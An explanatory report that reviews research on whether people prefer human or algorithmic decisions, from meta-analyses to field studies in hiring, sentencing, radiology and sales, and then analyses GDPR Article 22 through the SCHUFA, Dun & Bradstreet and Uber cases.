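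The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate results for all four combinations of high and low ratings. The table shows these results under three checks. Positive numbers indicate a preference for AI, and negative numbers a preference for humans.

| AI's capability | Need for personalization | Split at the median rating | Without 8 outliers | Without lower-quality studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
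| High | Low | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −0.47 | −0.67 |

People prefer the human if AI seems either less capable or too impersonal. Aversion is not strongest in the contexts where AI seems both, so the second failing adds nothing to the first. MIT's *How we really judge AI* quotes Lu as saying that appreciation occurs "only when both conditions are satisfied".

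Sorting the studies by logical reasoning or emotion worked less well. Thirteen coders also rated how much of each the 93 contexts involved, on scales from 1 to 6, but no combination that used either rating identified a set of contexts where people reliably preferred AI. Where AI seemed capable, reactions to it were on average slightly favourable in both emotional contexts (0.18) and unemotional ones (0.07), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. This counts against the view that people accept algorithms for unemotional tasks and refuse them for emotional ones. Whether it also counts against Castelo and colleagues is less clear, because a task such as guessing someone's weight can call for little logical reasoning and still have an objective answer.

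Results vary a lot around these averages. With the outliers removed, the researchers expect 80 percent of new studies in the favourable contexts to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so an occasional study would find mild aversion there too. They also checked whether journals had favoured some results over others. Published studies found more aversion than unpublished ones where capability was low and the need for personalization was high, but less where both were high.

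A bigger weakness is that the coders' ratings stand in for the participants' beliefs. Coders who think AI is good at forecasting sales probably share that opinion with the public, and that opinion is close to the preference the ratings are supposed to explain. The studies appeared between 2000 and 2022, so a coder's view of what AI can do may not match that of someone who took part in an experiment in 2000. Moral decisions don't fit the framework neatly. The pool includes Bigman and Gray's paper, but the framework has no separate category for people who accept that a machine would decide well and treat each case individually, yet still think it shouldn't make the decision.

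Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body. They also found more appreciation for AI when each participant evaluated only the AI or only the human than when participants compared the two. But when 52 of Logg's participants had to choose directly between an algorithm and another participant as their adviser, 75 percent chose the algorithm. The sample was small, and the participants probably did not consider the other adviser an expert.

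Countries with low unemployment showed more appreciation of algorithms, while countries with high levels of education and internet use showed more aversion to them. The unemployment result is consistent with people resenting software that threatens jobs, but countries differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence. The education result is evidence against the idea that aversion comes from ignorance of technology.

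Appreciation of algorithms was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour, and this is the difference that matters most for real decisions. A survey about automated lending may therefore overstate how ready the public is for it.

### Acting on advice and judging it

A separate meta-analysis, described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, compared decision-makers, who must accept or reject a recommendation, with bystanders, who only evaluate what a human or an AI has written. Decision-makers generally preferred the human, while bystanders showed no significant preference. For example, people rated an AI's health plan as highly as a human's but were more likely to adopt the plan if a human recommended it.

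The preference for humans shrank when the decision seemed psychologically distant, for instance when it had little to do with the person making it. This may help explain Logg's results. Her participants did act on the advice and could win a prize, but nothing in their own lives depended on a song's chart position.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled two decades of evidence on how consumers respond to AI, covering 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, people were averse to AI by 0.21 standard deviations. By the same calculation as before, the human would win about 56 percent of random pairings, a fairly weak preference. The researchers found smaller effects in more realistic experiments and argue that resistance is often an artifact of how it is studied.

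This finding and those of the other two meta-analyses could both be right, although they seem to conflict. If people favour humans more when they have to act, aversion should grow as experiments become more realistic. But an experiment can ask for a decision without being realistic, as when participants read about an imaginary illness and say which treatment they would accept. Rating the answers of a real app is more realistic, but it commits participants to nothing. Neither finding shows how people behave when the decision is both real and their own, as it is for an applicant waiting to hear about a loan.

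All three meta-analyses find that reactions depend heavily on context, and none supports a general claim that people hate or love algorithms. Qin's personalization and the marketing study's psychological distance are also closely related, since people are most likely to want individual attention when a decision is about themselves. The meta-analyses disagree about what causes the aversion that remains. Qin and colleagues attribute it to a judgment about the task, the marketing researchers mainly to having to act, and Zehnle and colleagues to the type of AI and the design of the experiment. Researchers who want to overcome aversion would need a different approach for each explanation, and may not need to do anything if the aversion is a laboratory artifact.

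The three meta-analyses probably draw on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears. The same caution applies to a fourth meta-analysis, by Li, Lai and Wang (2025) in *From Tools to Agents*, which pooled 287 results from more than 119,000 people and again found a small overall reluctance to accept AI.

### What greater capability leaves in place

If Qin and colleagues are right, better algorithms will win people over where personalization seems unnecessary, but hardly at all where it seems necessary. The table allows a rough comparison. When personalization seems unnecessary, going from low to high capability takes people from clear aversion (−0.47 without the outliers) to mild appreciation (0.27). When it seems necessary, the same step brings no improvement (−0.36 to −0.43).

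Two people applying for the same $31,000 car loan may feel differently about an automated decision. One has a steady income and a clean credit file, and wants a quick answer and a fair interest rate. If she believes the software is accurate, she has little reason to insist on an analyst. The other went bankrupt during an illness and has since recovered. He thinks only a person would understand this. Telling him that the new model makes a third fewer errors doesn't address his worry, since he never claimed the software was bad at ordinary files.

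The lender's head of credit is in a different position from both of them. She sees thousands of loans, none of them her own, and needs the portfolio to do well. Apart from her professional pride, she is more like Logg's participants than like a patient. So a system's capability should matter more to the people who adopt it than to the people it decides about. Distrust would then delay adoption less as systems improve, while some of the people being decided about would still ask for a human. Nobody has tested this directly, and the national security professionals are a reason not to assume that experts will follow good advice.

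*In Praise of Computation* reports that people facing a simple choice between a human and an algorithm split about equally across a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many people moved towards it, but many did not. Those who didn't may include people who care about something other than accuracy and people who didn't believe what they read.

The need for personalization might not always lead people to refuse algorithms either. People refuse for this reason only as long as they think a machine can't provide personalization, and describing an algorithm as one that considers individual characteristics already makes them more willing to accept it. The studies that Qin and colleagues pooled all appeared before chatbots that ask about a person's circumstances came into wide use. If the applicant with the bankruptcy could explain his illness to the lender's software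 and see the answer change, he might no longer ask for an analyst.

The comparison behind the prediction also can't show what happens when AI gets better at one task, because it covers different tasks, some that AI already seemed good at and some that it didn't. To find out, researchers would have to improve a system while keeping the decision the same, and see whether people who think their case is unusual change their minds.

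## Refusal outside the laboratory by professionals, customers and applicants

Distrust slows automation only if the distrustful person can refuse. A judge can ignore a computer-generated risk score, but the defendant can't stop the judge from using it. A customer who dislikes one lender's software can apply to another lender, if she can find one that works differently.

The effect of a refusal also depends on who refuses. When professionals override a system, their employer loses some of the benefit it paid for and may decide not to extend the system to other work. When customers leave, the firm loses sales, which gives it a reason to postpone automation or keep quiet about it. Applicants and others who have nowhere else to go can complain, sue or vote, but the system keeps running in the meantime. A survey showing widespread distrust of automated decisions is therefore a poor guide to how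 much automation will be delayed, unless it separates these groups.

In most laboratory experiments, everyone could refuse, and refusing cost at most a few dollars. Outside the laboratory, people who refuse may lose a sale or a job, or have to wait several days.

### Managers and judges who overrule a score

Employers often let managers overrule a hiring test, in the belief that managers learn things from meeting applicants that the test doesn't measure. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined this belief at 15 firms employing low-skilled service workers. *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, a trade-press report from ERE, puts the sample at 300,000 hires. The firms introduced a job test at different times across 131 locations, according to an earlier version of the paper, and workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer.

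Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with similar applicant pools and found that those who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires. The researchers attribute this to bias or poor judgment rather than better knowledge of the applicants. However, exceptions were not randomly assigned, and unpleasant working conditions at a location might both force its manager to compromise and make workers leave sooner. How long someone stays is also only one measure of a good hire. Still, the test lengthened employment even though managers could overrule it, so their overrides reduced its benefit but did not eliminate it.

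Judges can have better reasons to depart from a score. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received predictions of reoffending and sentencing recommendations based on them. The scores affected sentences. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones. But judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and the researchers detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Over time, the judges appeared to use the scores less.

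The pattern of the departures suggests that the judges had other aims. A risk score predicts reoffending, while a judge also has to consider blame and may spare a young defendant prison even though young people reoffend more often. A judge can accept the forecast and disagree about what should follow from it, which isn't algorithm aversion. Whatever the judges' reasons, the departures disappoint reformers, who often promote these tools with the explicit goal of reducing incarceration, as Stevenson and Doleac (2018) note in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia.

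### Radiologists with a more accurate adviser

Records of overrides rarely show what the professional would have decided without the system. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured this by having 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The X-rays came from past cases, so no patient's care depended on the answers, but the radiologists worked with an interface much like their usual one.

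The cases came from 324 patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists each read 60 cases four times, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

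By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions narrowed the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3 percent. If every radiologist had moved by the same share, their weight of advice would be about 0.18, well below the usual 0.3. Seeing the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. It made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when the AI was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

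Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both readings drew on the same image. A simplified version of the researchers' model is

$$\text{final odds} = \text{own odds} \times L^{b}.$$

Here $L$ is how many times more likely the AI's output is if the patient has the disease than if the patient doesn't, and $b$ is the weight the radiologist gives that output, where 1 is full weight. As an invented example, suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and thinks the disease is as likely as not, so her odds are 1. Taken alone, the AI's output has an $L$ of 4. But that output reflects the same shadow, so it should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which gives a probability of 60 percent. If she gives the AI half weight and overlooks the overlap,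 she multiplies her odds by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ and arrives at 67 percent, which is too high even though she underweighted the AI.

Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not correct the second mistake. The researchers calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. This weakens the case for hospitals to adopt AI as an assistant in the hope of combining the strengths of both. The AI they studied was an academic model from 2019 that reads only images, so the best division of work may be different with a newer system.

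### Recruiters who discounted an AI's interviews

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) provides stronger evidence about a recent system, because its experiment took place in real hiring. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, it randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent used a language model to hold a spoken conversation and followed the recruiters' interview guide. Applicants also took a language and reasoning test. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

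The recruiters could discount what the AI had collected, though they did not recommend or reject the AI as a whole. In a survey after the experiment, 61 percent of them predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality. Forty-eight percent predicted that fewer of the people it interviewed would stay in the job, while 13 percent predicted that more would. Yet among applicants who had come to a recruitment site in person, recruiters gave the AI's interviews an average score of 2.01 out of 3, compared with 1.90 for their own.

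They then relied less on those scores. When the recruiter had conducted the interview, applicants who scored one standard deviation higher on it were 10 percentage points more likely to get an offer. When the AI had conducted it, the difference was about 7 points, and recruiters relied more on the language test instead. Part of this discount may have nothing to do with AI, because recruiters were comparing interviews they had conducted with interviews they hadn't, and they might have discounted a colleague's interviews just as much. The experiment had no comparison group to test this.

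The AI's interviews still led to more hires. Of every 10,000 applicants assigned to the AI, 973 received an offer, compared with 870 of every 10,000 assigned to a human. Of these, 542 and 462 respectively started work and stayed at least a month. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a revised version that workers hired through the AI's interviews were no less productive. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that these results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job.

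In this case, however, automating the interview moved the delay to the next step, where people still made the decision. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median time from the first interview contact to the offer decision was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human, probably because recruiters had to review a conversation they had not taken part in. The AI reached applicants sooner, but the whole process took a median of 22 days instead of 19, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

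### Customers who learned that the caller was a bot

Customers can refuse more easily, by not buying. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. The calls followed a tight script, which suited the chatbots of the time.

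When customers did not know that the caller was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling them before the conversation reduced the purchase rate by more than 79.7 percent. Customers who were told were curt with the bot, and their calls were much shorter. They thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it worked the same way in both cases. The effect was weaker if the disclosure came later or the customer had used AI before.

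Luo and colleagues attribute their result to a prejudice against machines, and the difference in perceived knowledge is hard to explain otherwise. But the result isn't a clear case of algorithm aversion, because they measured the bot's competence by its sales, and a customer has no reason to prefer a caller who is better at selling to her. A customer who hangs up because the caller is a machine may lose nothing. The company, however, loses most of its sales if it discloses the bot at the start of the call. It may respond by keeping its human callers, which delays automation, or by using the bot without disclosing it, which doesn't.

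### Applicants who could choose

The Philippine job applicants had much more to lose than someone answering a sales call. The AI identified itself as an AI at the start of each interview and said that a human would make the hiring decision. Of the applicants who were given a choice and made one, 78 percent chose the AI.

| Applicants who could choose | Share who chose the AI |
|---|---|
| Applied in person at a recruitment site | 69% |
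| Applied remotely | 82% |
| Expected AI to affect them positively at work | 77% |
| Expected a balance of good and bad effects | 72% |
| Expected AI to affect them negatively | 65% |

The last three rows come from a customer survey that only about 14 percent of invited applicants completed, so those rows are less reliable than the first two. About two-thirds of those who expected AI to affect them badly still chose to talk to an AI.

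The way the company offered the choice may have raised these figures. If applicants didn't answer the invitation in time, the voice agent called them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Applicants who wanted to start right away could continue with the agent, so those who chose the AI on that call may have had little preference either way.

Applicants interviewed by an AI found the conversation less natural than those interviewed by a human did, but they were about as likely to recommend the company. Among those who answered the survey, 3.3 percent said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender after an AI interview, compared with 6.0 percent after a human one. The exact gap is uncertain because these percentages are based on a few dozen complaints, but some applicants may have had a good reason to avoid a human interviewer.

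Choosing the AI could also hurt an applicant's chances, because those who chose it scored lower on average in both the language and reasoning tests, and an employer that noticed this could treat the choice as a sign of weakness. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model of this problem that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment. In the model, applicants benefit from having a choice as long as the employer ignores what they choose. If the employer uses the choice in hiring, weaker applicants do worse than if the company had assigned interviewers at random, even when they know how the employer will interpret their choice.

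### Why customers hung back and applicants did not

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt that people simply got used to AI between 2019 and 2025. They studied calls urging borrowers to make late payments and found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones. Replacing the AI with human callers after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers first called by AI had still repaid 1 percent less of the original late payment than those called only by humans. The researchers suspect that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. If so, AI callers would be less effective even with borrowers who had no objection to AI.

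Both sets of calls asked people for money. The customers in the sales experiment had not asked for a call, could hang up without losing anything and had no option of speaking to a human instead. The experiment therefore measured their willingness to buy from a bot, rather than their choice between a bot and a person. The applicants wanted the interview and could get the job with either interviewer.

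Jabarian and Henkel suggest that convenience was a main reason applicants chose the AI, which could interview them at any hour, including right after the invitation. The lower share among applicants at recruitment sites fits this explanation, because people who have already made the trip gain less from flexible timing. But these were different people from the remote applicants, and a recruiter asked them in person which interviewer they wanted, so some may have felt awkward about choosing the AI. Convenience also can't be the only reason, since 69 percent of the on-site applicants still chose the AI.

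The sales bot was also designed to change the customer's mind, while the voice agent collected answers for a human to judge. Applicants who chose the voice agent were therefore not agreeing to let an AI decide whether to hire them. The meta-analyses left open whether people avoid AI when a decision is real and their own. These applicants' choices show that many people will talk to an AI with a job at stake, but not whether they would accept its hiring decision.

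Disclosure doesn't always put people off. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports experiments, one of them on social media, in which people responded better to advertisements when they knew that ChatGPT had helped to write them. But readers of an advertisement don't have to talk to the machine, and they may have been judging the advertiser rather than the software. A company could distinguish between these explanations by disclosing its bot to customers who had called for help themselves, or by offering applicants an AI that made the hiring decision.

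A low response rate can also have causes other than distrust. *Better Together* (2025) describes a hiring experiment in which 4,323 applicants for four jobs were invited to an AI interview and only 1,108 completed it. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and the researchers attribute a similar completion rate in a second experiment to the length of the interview. Without a comparable human interview, an employer could easily mistake applicants' reluctance to spend that much time for distrust of AI.

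### Using a system without trusting it

In the Philippine experiment, about 22 percent of the applicants who chose between a human and the AI asked for the human. When the company assigned applicants to the AI, only 5 percent of the recorded interviews ended because the applicant refused to continue with it. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so most of the people who would have chosen a human apparently accepted the AI when they had no choice. The comparison is rough because the 5 percent excludes applicants who never answered the AI's call. Still, a company that offered only the AI would have seen a 5 percent refusal rate and might have concluded that almost no applicants minded.

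Those who stayed on the line had a practical reason, since applicants had to complete the interview before they could take the test, and the test was required for an offer. Any distrust they felt did not delay the company's use of AI.

People may also rely on an algorithm less than their stated trust suggests. Only 16 percent of the radiologists who answered the closing survey called the AI inaccurate, and 13 percent thought it unlikely to help in clinical practice. Yet radiologists as a group gave its predictions too little weight. A hospital relying on their stated trust would have overestimated how much the AI would change their diagnoses.

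Laboratory experiments are therefore most informative about people who can easily refuse, such as a customer on a sales call or a manager who may overrule a test. They are much less informative about an applicant who needs the job, and least informative about a defendant whose judge has already read the score. Such people can dislike the system as much as anyone in the laboratory without slowing its adoption, unless a competitor offers them an alternative or the law lets them insist that a person decide.

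## Article 22 of the GDPR, element by element

Article 22 of the GDPR is the main European Union law that might help a loan applicant who distrusts a lender's software. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can request human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

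Lawyers have argued over nearly all of these terms. Their meaning determines whether a lender needs an analyst for every application or only when a customer complains.

### From the French act of 1978 to the GDPR

The rule goes back to the French data protection act of January 1978. Article 2 of that act barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Public authorities and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The word "solely" in Article 22 comes from this compromise.

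In 1995 the EU's Data Protection Directive extended the idea to every member state. Its Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated them, such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. In its 1992 explanation of the draft, the European Commission worried that human decision-makers might give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software because it looks objective, and abdicate their responsibility, which psychologists call automation bias. Article 15 did little about this, because it stopped applying once a person had a real part in the decision, however much that person deferred to the software.

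A directive takes effect through national laws, and governments implemented this one differently. Some banned decisions made about people by automated means alone. Britain instead let a person notify a company in writing that it must not make such decisions about her.

The GDPR, which has applied directly in all member states since May 2018, replaced Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive with Article 22. Unlike Article 15, Article 22 does not require that the processing evaluate someone's personal characteristics. It also adds explicit consent as an exception and names human intervention as a safeguard. The directive let a company automate a decision about a contract if the decision gave the customer what she had asked for. Article 22 has no such rule, so an automated approval needs a legal justification just as a refusal does.

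### When a score is already the decision

A bank refused a loan to an applicant in Germany after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA. The applicant sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a score could itself be a decision.

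In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau itself makes an automated decision by calculating a score if a lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges thought "decision" broad enough to include a calculation. They also relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a consumer loan in almost every case where the score was too low.

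Their main concern was a gap in protection. If the law treated only the bank as making a decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but would not owe her an explanation. Treating the score itself as a decision puts the legal duties on the company that has the information.

This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end. If a bank's analyst signs every refusal but nearly always follows the score, the decision was already made when the score was produced, with no person involved. The bureau must then rely on one of the article's exceptions. It usually has no contract with the applicant, so it will often need a national law that authorises its scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about whether the German provision on scoring was compatible with EU law, and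 the Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

The ruling doesn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. A bank that refuses 99 percent of applicants below a cut-off clearly relies on it strongly, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 60 percent does. Credit bureaus now have a reason to ask lenders to confirm that they weigh other facts too. Some lenders do, but others may sign the confirmation without doing so.

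### "Solely automated" in a process with several stages

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), published two years before the SCHUFA ruling, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale identified five complications in applying Article 22 to decisions made in several stages, including where in the process the decision occurs. Most of these complications arise at an ordinary car lender.

Suppose software handles 1,000 applications, approving 600, rejecting 150 and sending 250 to an analyst. The lender can truthfully say that people examine a quarter of its applications, but nobody examined the 150 that the software rejected. Binns and Veale warn that a process can have adequate human input in general and still be fully automated for some of the people in it. It therefore makes sense to assess human involvement for each customer rather than on average across the whole process.

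Software can also settle the matter before a person becomes involved. If it cuts 2,000 job applications to 50 and a recruiter hires from those, software alone has rejected 1,950 applicants, however conscientiously the recruiter chooses among the rest. Such earlier steps can matter more than the final one, but they are easy to miss when attention is on the final choice.

Binns and Veale also ask whether a decision is significant because of what it could do to someone or only if it actually harms them. The lender's software decides alone on 750 of the 1,000 customers. If possible effects are enough, Article 22 covers all 750. If only actual harm counts, it covers at most the 150 refusals, and the lender can't know whether the rule applies to a customer until the software has decided. For loans the broader reading seems better, since an approval leads to a binding contract.

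They doubted that courts and regulators could produce clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic processes. The SCHUFA ruling partly supports their doubt. Under the Court's test, a credit bureau that sends the same score to two lenders may be making a decision in one case and not the other, depending on how each lender uses it.

The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, wrote in its 2018 guidelines that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person reviewing a decision needs the authority and competence to change it, though regulators differ on how to test this.

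### Legal or similarly significant effects

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for instance by cancelling a contract or refusing a welfare benefit. The meaning of "similarly significant" is less certain. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. (Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but can't override its articles.) The Working Party added decisions that affect access to health care or education. It thought targeted advertising usually falls below the threshold, unless it exploits people's vulnerabilities.

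A small sum doesn't necessarily put a decision below the threshold. In the Austrian case on explanations discussed below, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The Court of Justice answered the questions in that case on the basis that there had been an automated decision under Article 22.

Temporary decisions are harder to assess. A driver loses little if a platform locks her account for ten minutes while it checks a photograph, but she may miss her rent if the lock lasts a week. Article 22 sets no minimum duration, so a company that automates short suspensions has to judge when they become long enough to have a significant effect.

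### The three exceptions

The contract exception is the most useful to lenders and employers, but it applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. Software may not meet that test just because it is cheaper or faster than an analyst. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice interpreted similar wording elsewhere in the GDPR to require processing to be objectively indispensable to the contract. If judges apply the same standard to Article 22, a lender that already employs many analysts will struggle to show that it has to let software decide.

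The Working Party interpreted necessity somewhat more generously. It gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and can't in practice find suitable candidates without automated sifting. On this view, the volume of work can make automation necessary. A small lender with 40 applications a day would struggle to make that argument, even if its software were as good as a large bank's.

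The second exception lets the EU or a member state authorise automated decisions by law, for example to detect tax fraud. That law must protect people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests, but Article 22 doesn't require it to provide human review. Parliaments therefore have more freedom than companies to remove people from decisions. A statute could let a benefit office automate its refusals and offer a safeguard other than human review.

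The last exception is explicit consent, which must be freely given. A lender that offers only an automated decision will find it hard to show that applicants agreed freely. It could show this more easily if it let them choose between an instant answer from software and a slower one from an analyst. Many might choose the software, as 78 percent of the Philippine job applicants chose an AI interviewer over a human one. But the lender would have to keep enough analysts to handle the applications of those who chose a human decision.

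Even when one of these exceptions applies, a solely automated decision may use data about matters such as health, religion and ethnic origin only with the person's explicit consent or for a substantial public interest laid down in law, and only with suitable safeguards.

### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Article 22 begins by giving a person "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. Some lawyers concluded that a company may automate such decisions until the person invokes this right. The article's placement supports this reading, since it is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, beside the right to object to data processing. The EU directive on police data, adopted at the same time, expressly requires member states to prohibit comparable decisions, which suggests that the drafters would have written an explicit ban into Article 22 if they had wanted one.

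The Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anybody objects. The best argument for this reading comes from comparing what it requires of a lender with what the article would require if it applied only when somebody objected.

| | Article 22 as a right to invoke | Article 22 as a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| No exception applies | Software may decide, and a person reviews the decision if the customer objects | A person must take a meaningful part in every decision |
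| Contract or consent exception applies | Software may decide, and a person reviews the decision if the customer asks | Software may decide, and a person reviews the decision if the customer asks |

The contract and consent exceptions in Article 22 make a real difference only if the general rule is a prohibition. If the rule were only a right to invoke, the exceptions would change almost nothing, because a customer could get a human review with or without them. A right that must be invoked also doesn't help someone who doesn't know that software rejected her, since she won't think to object.

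In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice agreed with the Working Party. It described the rule as a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if the person concerned never invokes it.

The two readings lead to very different delays when no exception applies. A prohibition makes every applicant wait for an analyst, while a right to invoke adds that wait only for customers who object. Once the contract or consent exception applies, both readings require human review only on request. A lender that wants to answer in seconds therefore has to fit within an exception, which is why the meaning of "necessary" in the contract exception matters so much.

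The prohibition can also delay adoption. A lender that isn't sure whether Article 22 permits its software may keep its analysts until a court or regulator has ruled on a similar case, even if nobody at the lender distrusts the software.

### Human intervention and explanation

The safeguards under the contract and consent exceptions let a customer say what she thinks the software got wrong, challenge the decision and have a person review it, but the reviewer may refuse the loan again. The GDPR doesn't suspend the refusal while she waits. A company normally has one month to respond to a request under Article 22, and it can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. A response that takes that long is little help to a customer who needs a car to start a job next week.

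To contest an automated decision, a person needs to know what to challenge. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company. The customer sought an explanation of the assessment. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given enough information about the logic involved, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that ruling declined to demand more. The customer went back to court, and the case reached the Court of Justice.

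The judges decided in February 2025 that a company must explain to the person, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to obtain the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. It may be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

Suppose a customer needs 600 points for a contract and has 585, after a missed payment on her file lowered her score by 30 points. The company could tell her that without the missed payment she would have had 615 points and got the contract. She would learn little about the rest of the formula, but if the missed payment belongs to somebody else with the same name, she would know what to contest, and a reviewer could correct it in minutes.

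Dun & Bradstreet had objected that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest against the company's. National law can't give trade secrets automatic priority. This protects customers from a blanket refusal, but a dispute over secrecy can still delay by months or years an explanation of why a customer was turned down.

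### Uber's drivers

The Uber litigation shows how these elements apply when a company claims that people took part in a decision. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers from Britain and Portugal over alleged fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, to find out how it had reached those decisions. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that Uber employees had made the decisions.

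The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed this in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was more than symbolic, and had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. The deactivations therefore counted as solely automated, and Uber had to give the drivers information about the logic behind them. The ruling in effect left it to Uber to show what its reviewers did, which the drivers could not have proved from outside the company.

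A separate case began with complaints from French drivers. The Dutch Data Protection Authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands, and on 17 August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000 for automating driver suspensions. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, rounds the fine to €825 million. It was the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for transferring users' data to the United States.

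The decision concerned temporary and permanent deactivations. Uber had temporarily suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud, for instance because its systems concluded that they had taken detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. According to the authority, a computer had also sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. The authority objected that Uber had deactivated drivers without human involvement and without warning or adequately informing them. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers had suddenly lost their income and that a computer should not make decisions with such consequences on its own.

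Uber denied much of this and said it would appeal. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation decisions. But DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" permanently deactivated accounts through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did.

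Uber also called the fine disproportionate, saying that few drivers were affected and that it had deactivated only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it leaves out drivers whom Uber suspended on suspicion of fraud. The authority also calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, not from the number of drivers affected.

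If the appeal goes ahead, judges may have to decide whether a brief suspension is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. Uber reasonably argues that a suspected fraudster could go on cheating passengers while awaiting human review. This supports suspending first and reviewing quickly afterwards, which would require an exception and safeguards. It doesn't justify closing a driver's account over her ratings before anyone has looked at them, since low ratings seldom require urgent action.

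Sterling, reporting for Reuters, dates the incidents to 2018–2022, while DutchNews.nl dates them to 2020–2022. By Sterling's dates, the fine came about eight years after the first incidents and four years after the last. The appeal may take years, and courts often reduce or overturn large fines of this kind. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation, so drivers may wait even longer for any money.

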